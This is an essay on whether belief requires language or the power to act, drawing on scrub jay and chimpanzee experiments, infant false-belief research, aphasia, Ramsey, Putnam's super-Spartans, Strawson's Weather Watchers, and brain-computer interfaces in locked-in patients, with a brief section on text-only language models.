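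### Jays that remember what they hid

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays* (1998), Clayton and Dickinson used this habit to find out what the birds remember. The jays prefer wax worms to peanuts when the worms are fresh. They hid one food on one side of a sand-filled tray and, 120 hours later, the other food on the other side. They could search the tray four hours after that, when the worms were either 4 or 124 hours old, depending on which food they had hidden first. Some of the birds had learned that worms go bad over the longer interval.

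These birds searched first where they had hidden worms when the worms were 4 hours old, but searched for peanuts instead when the worms were 124 hours old. The experimenters had removed the food before the test, so the birds couldn't smell which side was better. Forgetting doesn't explain the switch to peanuts, because a second group of jays still remembered where the worms were after 124 hours and searched there. The experimenters had always replaced this group's old worms with fresh ones, so these jays had no reason to think the worms had rotted.

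The jays had learned about rotten worms from experience, so a sceptic can say that they followed a rule, such as avoiding the worm side after a long wait. But the sides changed, and a bird following that rule would still need a record of which food was on which side and how long ago it had hidden the food. It is hard to say what more a belief about where the worms are would require. Clayton and Dickinson reported in 1999 that jays also take account of what they want. After eating their fill of one food they had hidden, the birds searched for the other.

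### When the evidence changes

The chimpanzee studies test whether an animal responds to how good its evidence is, a question the rat and jay studies leave open. Schleihauf and colleagues gave each chimpanzee a clue to one of two hiding places and let it choose, then gave it a clue to the other place and let it choose again. In the first experiment, seeing the food counted as strong evidence and hearing it rattle in its container counted as weak, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments of this design with 15 chimpanzees.

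In both experiments, the animals changed their choice more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong one did. If the order had made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand times. This rules out the possibility that the animals were simply choosing whichever clue came last. But they could still have been more attracted to places where they had seen food than to places where they had heard a rattle, which would not involve reasons.

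A further experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, makes that explanation much harder to maintain. A chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that place. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, so the chimpanzee could see that it might have been looking at a picture. In the comparison condition, the screen was transparent, which left the original evidence intact. In a version with sound, the chimpanzee chose a container that rattled, and the experimenter then showed it either a stone or a leaf, of which only the stone could have made the rattle. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often after the picture and the stone than after the clear screen and the leaf.

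The picture and the stone only took away the reason for the first choice; they weren't evidence that the food was in the other place. An association between rattling and food doesn't obviously predict the result, since the rattle was the same in both conditions. A sceptic could suggest that the chimpanzees already connected stones with rattling and with a lack of food, but that would credit them with knowing what makes a rattle, which is close to the thing in dispute. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that the results show chimpanzees to be "really aware why you hold certain beliefs". That is a stronger claim, because an animal could stop relying on a clue without having any thoughts about its own beliefs, as a person may stop leaning on a wobbly railing.

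The psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey raise another worry, that animals in such studies may consider pieces of evidence one at a time and never compare them. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* addresses this. When old and new evidence were equally strong and pointed to different places, apes looked for more information, first checking the place they had originally favoured. An animal considering only the new evidence would have no reason to start there. Jones and Call, whose chimpanzees took a smaller certain reward when they had been guessing, also gave the animals information about the cup they had not chosen. The chimpanzees adjusted their choices in response, which suggests that they can work out where food is from where it isn't, without having words for "or" and "not".

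### Beliefs about beliefs

All these studies bear on whether animals have beliefs about levers, worms or apples. Other experiments test whether a creature without language understands that someone else can have a false belief. They matter to Davidson's claim that only a creature with language can have the concept of belief. A chimpanzee could believe that the apple is on the left and have no idea that anyone could think otherwise. Failing a false-belief test would therefore not show that it has no beliefs, unless Davidson's other premise, that every believer has the concept of belief, is true.

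Passing such tests, however, is excellent evidence that an animal has beliefs of some kind, for example about how another animal will behave, according to *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), another conference abstract. The abstract notes that researchers dispute whether passing shows an understanding of minds. An animal that passes without that understanding may still have beliefs.

The simplest studies are about knowledge. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game in which a subject chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing from three buckets. Both animals saw food go into one bucket, only the subject saw food go into another, and the third stayed empty. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the food the competitor knew about, since it was probably gone. This helped rule out the idea that chimpanzees just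 avoid any food that a rival has looked at.

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested whether apes can predict what someone with a false belief will do. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In one film, a man saw a person in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The man went away, and the costumed person left the scene. When the man returned to look for the person, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect the person to be. In a second film, about a stone and two boxes, the count was 17 of 22. The hidden person or stone was gone by then, so the apes weren't just looking at where it was.

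A split of 20 to 10 would come up by chance about one time in ten, so the first result is weak on its own. The second would come up by chance less than two times in a hundred. Heyes suggested that the apes' looks might come from simpler processes, such as remembering which things had appeared together. Alternatively, apes may have learned that individuals go to where they last saw a thing, without having any notion of what others believe.

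Kano and colleagues tried to test this in 2019. Some apes had learned up close that a new kind of barrier was opaque, while others had learned that a barrier that looked the same from a distance was see-through. The apes then watched a man stand behind such a barrier while an object moved. Only apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to look where he would mistakenly search. The man's visible behaviour was the same for both groups, so the apes must have used their own experience to work out what he could see. But a rule about what others have seen would also explain the result, and using such a rule would show a concept of seeing, not a concept of belief.

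### What infants may understand

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon ran a similar test on infants in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (2005). The infants watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes out of her sight. Infants look longer at unexpected events, and these infants looked longer when the woman reached into a box that didn't match her belief about where the toy was, even when she was wrong and the toy was in that box. In the same year, Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman objected that the infants might only be using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, or reacting to a new combination of woman, toy and place.

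Later studies using several methods found apparent belief understanding in toddlers. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) reports three nonverbal experiments in which 118 children aged 15 months judged characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location kept the characters from doing what they intended. But many other findings have not held up. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, cites a 2018 survey by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished studies with infants, children or adults. Failures and partial successes outnumbered full replications for every method.

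The best-known failure to replicate concerns a 2007 study of two-year-olds that used anticipatory looking, which means checking where a child looks before someone acts. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), Hernik, Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months with the original films. They concluded that the method does not reliably get children to predict what someone will do, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs. They did not claim that two-year-olds lack this understanding.

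ManyBabies 2, a large collaboration that includes researchers from successful and failed studies, started again with an easier question. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* tests whether people distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who doesn't. It does not test false belief. An animated character chases another, which goes through a forked tunnel and hides in a box at one exit, then moves to a box at the other. The chaser either sees all this or is away while it happens. Then the chaser enters the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds while a camera records which exit the viewer watches.

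The 703 adults behaved as the researchers predicted. By the estimates Zimmer includes, they spent about 58 per cent of their looking time at the exit near the hidden character when the chaser knew where it was, and about 38 per cent when the chaser didn't. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did the reverse, with about 56 per cent when the chaser knew and about 66 per cent when it didn't. Nobody has a good explanation for this. The toddlers looked at the correct exit in the earlier practice films, in which the chaser always knew where the character was, though less with each film. They may have been bored or failed to follow a complicated story, or they may not spontaneously keep track of what others know.

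Infant studies currently do little to refute Davidson's claim about the concept of belief, but they don't support his view that infants have no beliefs either. A toddler who finds a biscuit under the cup where she saw it go has shown something about her own belief, which the tunnel films don't test.

### Adults who have lost language

Adults can also lose most of their language when a stroke in the left half of the brain causes severe aphasia, an impairment of the ability to speak and understand language. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review studies of people with severe aphasia who can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems, reason about causes and work out what someone else is thinking. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described one such man, S.A., in 2000. He could no longer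 use or understand sentences but passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding others' false beliefs.

Fedorenko and her colleagues add that the brain areas that respond to language are largely inactive when healthy adults do many tasks of this sort. They also point to people whose language is fairly intact but whose reasoning is badly impaired. If they are right, the ability to use sentences is neither necessary nor sufficient for thinking.

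The aphasia cases are strong evidence against the idea that people think in the sentences of a spoken language. They are weaker evidence against Davidson, who never held that thinking is silent talking. S.A. had spoken for decades before his illness, so a Davidsonian can say that he got the concept of belief from conversation and kept it after he lost language. The aphasia cases don't rule this out, but a Davidsonian can't say the same about a jay, which never had language. The aphasia cases show that people can reason without currently having language, and the animal studies suggest that some simpler beliefs don't require ever having had it.

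### What the inference from action to belief uses

All of these studies rely on more than movement, and the apes watching the films moved only their eyes. A press, a reach or a glance is informative mostly because of what the experimenter knows about the animal and how the experiment varies its situation.

The experimenter has to know what the animal wants. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. If a chimpanzee wanted to avoid the apple, for instance, its reach for the left box would suggest that it believed the apple was on the right. Experimenters therefore use hungry animals and foods the animals are known to like, or they change what the animal wants, as Adams and Dickinson did with the pellets. It is much harder to know what a language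 model wants, if it wants anything.

The circumstances also have to vary. Bennett argued in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) that we can't interpret a one-off episode, and that we need to study how an animal responds to whole classes of situation. From one episode, we can't tell whether the dog barking up the oak thinks the cat is up there or would bark at any tree at the end of a chase. In the jay experiment, the same bird searched the same kind of tray after different intervals, and a second group with a different history searched it too. Each difference ruled out an explanation that would have fitted a single search. Variation matters most when it takes the animal out of situations for which evolution or training has already supplied the right response, because in those situations a habit and a belief lead to the same behaviour.

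Finally, the outcome has to matter to the animal. The devaluation test would not have worked on a rat that didn't care about pellets, because nobody could have made them less valuable to it. A chimpanzee that chooses the wrong box goes without the apple, so it has a reason to use what it knows. The toddlers in the tunnel films had little at stake in which exit they watched, which may be part of why their looks are so hard to interpret. An animal that didn't care how things turned out might still have beliefs, but it would be hard to tell from its behavior what they were.

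## Whether belief requires the power to act

The devaluation experiments used an animal's actions as evidence of what it believes. Many philosophers make the stronger claim that guiding action is what makes a state a belief. If they are right, a creature that cannot act has no beliefs, whatever its internal states.

### Ramsey's chicken and the map

The stronger claim owes a lot to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey thought we can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, but otherwise the chicken misses a meal. He suggested that any set of actions that is useful exactly when something is the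 case could count as a belief that it is the case, and that the belief is true when the actions are useful.

The chicken's behaviour doesn't establish that its belief is about poison, though, since avoiding the caterpillars would be just as useful if they were merely indigestible. Avoiding them is also useful only to a chicken that wants to stay healthy. Ramsey did not offer this as an account of all belief, and in the same essay he turned from the chicken to beliefs that people put into words.

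In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), Ramsey compared a basic belief to a map of the space around us "by which we steer". A map is a better model than a habit of avoidance, because one map can guide many different actions. A chimpanzee whose map shows the apple in the left box can go and get it, or can stay away from the box while a stronger rival is watching. Ramsey concluded that a generalisation about every caterpillar there will ever be isn't a belief of this basic sort, because it covers far more cases than anyone will meet and so nobody steers by most of it.

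He also used action to measure how strongly someone believes something. He did this in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, did not publish. A traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but isn't sure, and he sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Let *r* be the value to him of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of arriving at the wrong one, and *f* the inconvenience of crossing the fields. If *p* is his degree of belief that he is on the right road, then walking on without asking is worth *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w* to him on average. Asking is worth *r* − *f*. At the greatest inconvenience he would put up with, the two are equal, which gives

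*p* = 1 − *f* / (*r* − *w*).

If the right place is worth 100 to him and the wrong place is worth nothing, and he would accept an inconvenience of up to 30, his degree of belief is 0.7. The calculation assumes that people do whatever they think most likely to get them what they want. Ramsey knew that psychologists had given up this assumption, but thought it close enough to the truth for cases like this one.

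Ramsey considered the objection that we believe many things without ever acting on them, and replied that a belief only has to be something that would lead to action in suitable circumstances. In the same way, we call arsenic poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody ever does.

### Believing and pretending

Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, have turned Ramsey's idea into a general formula. If someone wants *q* and believes that doing *a* would bring about *q*, she is disposed to do *a* unless she wants something else more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the belief and the desire typically cause an intention to do *a*, so someone whose arms are tied can still fit the formula. The entry lists three other causal relations that functionalists often consider typical of belief: people come to believe what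 follows from their other beliefs, they come to believe what they plainly perceive, and they tend to assert what they believe.

The formula is appealing partly because it seems to distinguish believing from imagining or supposing. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a man who walks onto a bridge with determined steps. If he doesn't want to drown, this shows he believes the bridge is safe. Merely supposing it was safe, for the sake of argument, would not have led him to walk onto it.

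In *On the Aim of Belief* (2000), David Velleman argued that the formula fails to distinguish belief from imagining, because imagining can move us in the same way. A child who pretends to be an elephant treats a chair as a pail of water and bends down to drink from it. Velleman thought it too calculating, and too adult, to suppose that she wants to behave like an elephant and works out how. Instead, she imagines that there is a pail of water, and this moves her as a belief would. He concluded that belief differs from imagining in its aim. On his account, to accept something is to be disposed to behave as would be desirable if it were true, and to believe it is to accept it as a result of mechanisms designed to track the truth.

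Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, reply that it is not enough for imagination to explain some pretending. Velleman needs imagining to play the same part in action as belief, and it doesn't seem to. We seldom act on what we imagine, and when we do, it is apparently because we want to act it out. Velleman had already answered that a child who imagines being an elephant also knows that she isn't one, and that this knowledge holds her back. But that makes belief look rather different from imagining. A child pretending that a chair holds water goes to the kitchen when she is thirsty, and she is not surprised to find no water in the chair.

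Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, argues that our beliefs determine whether and when we act on what we imagine. O'Brien, in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, objects that "behaving as if something were true" can describe more than one way of being motivated, so a belief and an imagining could both fit the phrase while playing different motivational roles. A conference abstract, *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026), holds that all recent accounts on which imagining motivates action still face the objection that intermediate beliefs do the motivating.

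Glüer and Wikforss also discuss "alief", a proposed mental state that moves people to act but is largely unresponsive to evidence. The usual example is someone who trembles on a glass walkway that she knows is safe. They think defenders of alief face a dilemma. If alief gives the person a reason for what she does, it is hard to distinguish from an irrational belief. If it doesn't, it is unclear whether the behavior it explains is intentional action.

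Glüer and Wikforss seem to have the stronger argument, but their own solution gives action a smaller role. They propose to characterise belief by everything it does, including its sensitivity to evidence and the reasons it provides for further beliefs. A thinker that cannot move could have states that do much of this. Even if Velleman is right, he has shown only that guiding action isn't enough to make a state a belief. It could still be necessary, and it is on his own definition, since a creature with no disposition to behave would accept nothing. Cases of children pretending can't settle whether it is necessary, because children can act.

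### The super-Spartans

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) imagined people whose outward signs don't match their mental states. He was arguing against a weakened form of logical behaviourism, which holds that statements about behaviour follow from statements about minds because of what the words mean. He compared pain with polio. Doctors first knew polio by its symptoms, but after they discovered the virus, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. Putnam argued that pain, similarly, normally causes wincing and groaning but doesn't consist of them.

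Putnam's "super-Spartans" feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but for ideological reasons they have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat, and they mention their pain only in pleasant, even voices. To answer the objection that their children would still cry, Putnam supposed that after millions of years their children are born already speaking the language and sharing the adults' attitudes. In a further version, the "X-worlders" won't even admit to feeling pain, and pretend not to know the word. Yet one of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family.

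Putnam also explained how outsiders could find this out. Suppose scientists discovered waves coming from human brains that they could decode into the person's unspoken thoughts, and the same method produced coherent sentences from X-worlders' brains. The best explanation would be that these were the X-worlders' thoughts, though this would not be certain. If scientists then found a second kind of wave and decoded it into X-worlders laughing at how they had fooled the Earth people, we should reconsider that explanation.

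Schwitzgebel, who holds a dispositional theory of belief, answers Putnam in *Why I evince no worry about super-spartans* (2017). He imagines a planet with one small pool of water, whose inhabitants are so determined to keep it pure that they have invented membranes that instantly wrap any sugar cube that falls in. Sugar never dissolves there, but it is still soluble, because soluble things are those that dissolve when nothing interferes. Likewise, the X-worlders' determination to hide their pain interferes with their disposition to show it. They also keep their inner dispositions, such as the tendency to say certain things to themselves.

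A reader of the post asked how anyone can tell a blocked disposition from an absent one. Schwitzgebel conceded that this worried him about his own view, and said that for now he relied on which description is useful. The super-Spartans are an easier case than most, because Putnam says their restraint takes great effort, so we know they are holding something back.

Pain may also be a poor guide to belief, and Schwitzgebel accepts a dispositional account of belief but not of pain. The equivalent example for belief would be a whole people like the Muscovite who hid his opinion of Stalin's purges, all trained never to show such an opinion. Any of them would act on the belief if the fear or shame went away, so the example shows that belief can exist without behaviour, but not that it can exist without a readiness to behave.

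### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson imagined creatures that have beliefs but no readiness to act. The Weather Watchers are intelligent beings rooted to the ground of their planet and deeply interested in the local weather. They see clouds gather, expect rain, hope for sun and feel disappointed when it doesn't come. But they are physically unable to act, have no disposition to act, and never even try to move.

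Strawson's Weather Watchers differ from a paralysed person in having no dispositions to act. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, says that a paralysed person remains an agent, and that part of what frustrates her is having dispositions that don't lead to actions. Strawson was arguing against what he called neobehaviourism, the assumption that one cannot want something without being disposed to public behaviour.

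The obvious reply is that the Weather Watchers do have such dispositions, since they would walk into the sun if they had legs and knew how to use them. Strawson blocked this reply with the rule that a disposition's trigger can't include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan illustrates the rule by saying that he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, but a pile of the chemicals in his body isn't, even though it would applaud if someone arranged it into him. Strawson would say that the Weather Watchers are at most disposed to acquire dispositions. Milligan reports that some commentators think this distinction is a quibble, and cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998).

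Milligan thinks the point is more than a quibble, and wants a stricter rule that also excludes changes in what the agent thinks desirable or effective. Without it, we could say that Gandhi was disposed to commit murder, because he would have tried to if he had come to believe murder was desirable.

Milligan also supports Strawson with more ordinary examples. A man may sincerely want a friend's theory about a distant planet to be right, and so want the planet to be that way, though he can do nothing to change the planet. The example works less well for belief, because someone who believes that the friend is right can bet on it. Ordinary people can put almost any belief to some use, though they can't do the same with many of their wishes, but the Weather Watchers can't even place bets.

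### Four versions of the requirement

"Belief requires action" can mean at least four things, and the thought experiments have different implications for each. Putnam's super-Spartans hide pain, but the table adapts the example to a hidden belief.

| Version | What a believer needs | Super-Spartans and X-worlders | Weather Watchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Movement** | To be acting on the belief now | Refute it | Refute it |
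| **Readiness** | To be disposed to act on it, even if something prevents this | Leave it standing | Refute it, if such creatures are possible |
| **History** | To have acted at some time in the past | Leave it standing, since they act in countless other ways | Refute it, if such creatures are possible |
| **Reasoning** | To use the belief in drawing conclusions and in forming expectations, hopes and plans | Leave it standing | Leave it standing |

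A sleeping chimpanzee still has beliefs, which already counts against the view that belief requires actual movement. Ramsey required only a readiness to act. He thought a belief would lead to action in suitable circumstances, just as arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it. This is probably what most philosophers mean when they call belief a guide to action.

On the less familiar history version, a creature can lose the power to act and keep its beliefs. Someone might hold this because she thinks a state comes to be about boxes through the creature's past dealings with boxes. Davidson defended something close to this in 1987. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact replica of him, ready to do everything he would do. He held that the replica would have no thoughts, because it had never come across any of the things it seemed to talk about. But the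 replica lacks any past contact with the world, and perceiving might supply that contact without acting. The Weather Watchers, for example, have come across plenty of weather. X-worlders who are born fully formed refute only a narrower history requirement, that a creature must at some time have shown the particular state in question.

Neither story is a counterexample to the reasoning version, and it is hard to see how any story could be. If a state never affected what a creature concluded, expected or hoped, we would have no reason to call it a belief, just as we have no reason to say that someone believes a sentence she has memorised in a language she doesn't know.

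### Are the Weather Watchers really believers?

The answer depends largely on whether the story of the Weather Watchers is coherent. Interpretationists have to deny that the Weather Watchers have beliefs, because there is no behaviour to interpret. Dretske's view also excludes them, because it requires a believer's inner states to be poised to guide behaviour. Philosophers who hold these views can say that the story only sounds coherent. Putnam faced a similar objection from behaviourists. He granted that a story may hide a contradiction, but complained that after thirty years they had neither a convincing example of the deeper kind of absurdity they talked about nor a method for finding one. It is fair to ask Strawson's critics, too, where the absurdity in his story lies.

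Being unable to act doesn't seem to remove the difference between a Weather Watcher's belief that rain is coming and a daydream of rain, even though that difference was supposed to show up in action. A Weather Watcher that expects rain gives up the expectation when the clouds blow over, and is surprised if it then gets wet, while one that is daydreaming can go on picturing rain under a clear sky. The two states differ in their sensitivity to evidence and in what follows from them, which Glüer and Wikforss count among the marks of belief.

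Desire is harder than belief to explain without action. If a Weather Watcher's hope for sun has no tendency to make it seek sun, it is unclear what makes the state a hope and not a fear. Strawson answers that wanting something is primarily connected with being pleased if it happens, and only secondarily with doing anything about it. A critic can then ask what makes a feeling one of pleasure, if not that creatures seek more of it. Anyone persuaded by the X-worlders will reply that pleasure and pain feel as they do whatever behaviour follows. But an X-worlder in pain at least wants to scream, while a Weather Watcher doesn't want to do anything. The case that Weather Watchers have beliefs therefore seems stronger than the case that they have hopes, which is awkward for anyone who, like Ramsey, explains belief and desire together.

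Dispositionalists who count private reactions can allow that Weather Watchers have beliefs, since a Weather Watcher that believes rain is coming is disposed to feel surprise at a dry afternoon and to infer that the ground will be wet. But this view departs from the readiness version, because it makes outward action only one of several ways a belief can manifest, and a creature could lack it altogether.

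In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) argues that dispositionalism fails even if it counts inner responses, and defends a representationalism on which people store beliefs in a variety of formats. A representationalist can easily accept that the Weather Watchers have beliefs, as long as their representations of the weather are available for reasoning.

The Weather Watchers example is a fairly persuasive argument that the meaning of "belief" does not include the power to act. It is weaker evidence about how believers come to exist, since one may doubt that evolution would give such rich minds to creatures that could never use them to survive.

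### Which version could a text-only model meet?

A text-only model has no body to move, so whether it meets the movement version depends on whether producing a sentence counts as acting. Whether it meets the history version depends on whether the predictions it made in training count as actions. It made a vast number of them, and developers adjusted it after each batch. The model never opened a box itself, but it learned from the writing of people who had.

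For the readiness version, it matters whether engineers who connect the model to tools are removing an obstacle, as if they had cut the ropes from someone's arms, or making an agent out of something that wasn't one, which Strawson's rule forbids. If they add only a channel for commands, and the model at once uses what it had already registered about where a file is, they seem to have removed an obstacle. If the model needs a great deal of new training before it can do anything with that information, they seem to have made a new agent.

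The reasoning version requires neither a body nor tools. A model may read that the apple is in the left box and that someone has swapped the two boxes, then answer that the apple is now on the right. Does it use a state that represents the apple's position, and that it would also use to answer quite different questions, or does it only continue the text in a way that usually fits?

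## Paralysed and locked-in people

The Weather Watchers are imaginary, but a few real people have been unable to move and later described what they were thinking at the time. On 10 January 1946, the American anaesthetist Scott Smith had his colleagues inject him with a purified extract of curare, a plant poison that stops nerves from working the muscles. Doctors had begun using curare to relax patients during operations, and some thought it also made patients unconscious. According to The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, Smith was uncomfortable with operating on people who were paralysed but not sedated. His colleagues recorded his brain's electrical activity to check that he was awake, and published a time-stamped account in 1947.

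Smith stayed awake while he was unable to move or breathe unaided, and he later described what had happened to him and how badly he had wanted one deep breath. The experiment had only one subject and relied on his memory, though his colleagues had their own notes to compare with his report. His report is hard to explain unless he was forming beliefs while paralysed, such as that he wasn't getting enough air. But Smith would have taken that breath if he could, so the experiment is consistent with Ramsey's view that a belief only has to be ready to guide action.

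### Locked-in syndrome

Illness and injury can paralyse people for years. In locked-in syndrome, a person is conscious but can move almost nothing, usually because of damage to the pons, part of the brainstem. The late stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, can have the same effect. Most locked-in people can still answer questions by moving their eyes. In the completely locked-in state, the eyes are paralysed too. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, point out that this makes it impossible even to detect that the person is conscious.

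Doctors have not agreed on a definition that separates the locked-in state from the completely locked-in state. According to *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022), the usual criterion is whether the person has any means of communicating. So a better sensor could stop someone from counting as completely locked in, without any change in the person. The diagnosis describes the evidence available to other people and leaves open what the person believes.

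### Following instructions in the brain alone

Nobody knows whether some patients with severe brain injuries are conscious. In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman who had been diagnosed as being in a vegetative state after a road accident. People in this state sleep and wake but show no sign of awareness. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and walking through her house while they tracked blood flow in her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scans showed activity in an area that helps to plan movements when they asked about tennis, and in areas that people use to find their way around when they asked about the house. Healthy volunteers produced the same patterns.

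Two sets of critics objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered these patterns automatically. Owen and his colleagues replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that more data and other imaging research ruled this out, and that the simplest explanation was still that she was aware. Her brain activity had also lasted about half a minute, until they told her to rest, as we would expect if she was following an instruction. That seems too long for a reflex response to a word.

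In 2010, Martin Monti, Owen and others published a study in which they scanned 54 patients with severe brain injuries. Five could produce the right patterns on request. The researchers then asked one of the five, a young man, six questions about his family, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine tennis for "yes" and walking around for "no". The scans matched the true answer to five of the questions, and for the sixth showed too little activity to interpret. Someone guessing would get five out of five right about three times in a hundred. An automatic reaction to words is a poor explanation here, because the correct response depended on facts about his family.

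Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied how common such patients are. At six centres, researchers asked adults with severe brain injuries to do things like imagining tennis or opening and closing a hand. They measured the patients' brain responses with fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. Of 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) had brain activity indicating that they were following the commands.

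*Can she hear me?* applies a figure of up to one in four to patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, also called the vegetative state. That is a little high, because more than half of the 60 patients were in a minimally conscious state, meaning they showed some signs of awareness, such as following things with their eyes. The percentages Bodien and colleagues report work out at about one in five for patients in a coma or vegetative state.

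These methods miss many people. Another 112 patients could follow commands at the bedside, but the scans and EEG detected this in only 43 of them. The researchers had set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, and holding an image in mind for minutes is harder than squeezing a hand. So a negative result is very weak evidence that the patient is unaware. We should also be careful with positive results. When patients had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than chance, and the proportion of positives ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another. The researchers suggest that awareness may fluctuate, or that the two techniques measure different things.

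Someone who imagines playing tennis because a researcher asked her to, or to signal that the answer to a question is yes, is doing something for a reason. If that counts as action, these patients act without moving. The scans are good evidence that belief can survive the loss of movement, but they can't show that it survives the loss of action in this wider sense.

### Spelling with a few neurons

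Before 2022, attempts to let completely locked-in people spell out sentences had failed. One proposed explanation was that they had lost their intentions after a long time without sensation or movement, and another was that the disease had damaged their thinking. The first is especially relevant here because someone who had lost all intentions but still had beliefs would be something like a Weather Watcher.

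Chaudhary and colleagues tested a man with ALS who was born in 1985 and had lost the ability to walk by the end of 2015. He communicated first with an eye tracker, then by eye movements that his family interpreted, then through a system that measured the electrical signals from his eyes. That system last worked for him in February 2019. The next month, surgeons implanted two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement.

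At first, the researchers found no consistent response in the implant's signals when they asked him to imagine or attempt moving his hand, tongue or foot. On the 86th day, they turned the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone he could hear and asked him to match its pitch to a target. He could change the tone at the first attempt. He then learned to hold it high for "yes" and low for "no" while a synthesised voice read out groups of letters and then single letters. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* reports that he had to confirm each selection by making it a second time. In the training rounds before spelling, he got 86.6 per cent of 5,700 trials right.

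From day 106 he could write what he liked, at about one character a minute. He asked for his head to be higher when visitors came, for gel on his eyes more often, and for goulash soup and a beer, which his carers would have to give him through a feeding tube. He invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. He wrote some messages in English because he knew that two of the experimenters were not native German speakers. His choice of English is very good evidence of belief, since it depended on what he thought other people would understand.

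The same group's earlier work is a reason to examine these results carefully. In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and others reported that four completely locked-in people had answered yes-or-no questions through a cap that measured blood oxygen in the brain. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in 2019, after another researcher disputed the analysis and the German Research Foundation found scientific misconduct. Birbaumer and Chaudhary defended the work.

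The 2022 result also has weaknesses. The man produced intelligible text on only 44 of the 107 days on which he tried, and the three people who judged whether it was intelligible had all co-authored the study. His family or the experimenters sometimes had to decide what a misspelled message meant. But his messages are a different kind of evidence from a statistical difference between two brain signals. He spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's in the first three days, and later wrote long, specific requests that would be very hard to get by reading meaning into random letters.

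His case is less decisive against the idea that intentions die out, because he had gone only about four or five months without reliable communication when he began to spell. In a later analysis, his eye signals also still differed slightly between "yes" and "no", though too unreliably to be useful. Someone who has been unable to affect anything for ten years might be different. Still, the failure to find any trace of attempted movement did not mean that this man had stopped wanting things or trying to get them.

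### Decoding unspoken words

Putnam imagined scientists reading the X-worlders' unspoken thoughts from waves their brains gave off. A limited version now exists. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of four people with severe speech problems. Three could still make sounds that strangers couldn't understand, and the fourth, who was on a ventilator, communicated only by eye movements.

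The researchers asked participants to imagine saying words without trying to say them. The patterns for each word resembled those for attempted speech but were weaker. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the system decoded three participants' imagined sentences in real time and got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. With 125,000 words, the error rate for two of them was between 26 and 54 per cent.

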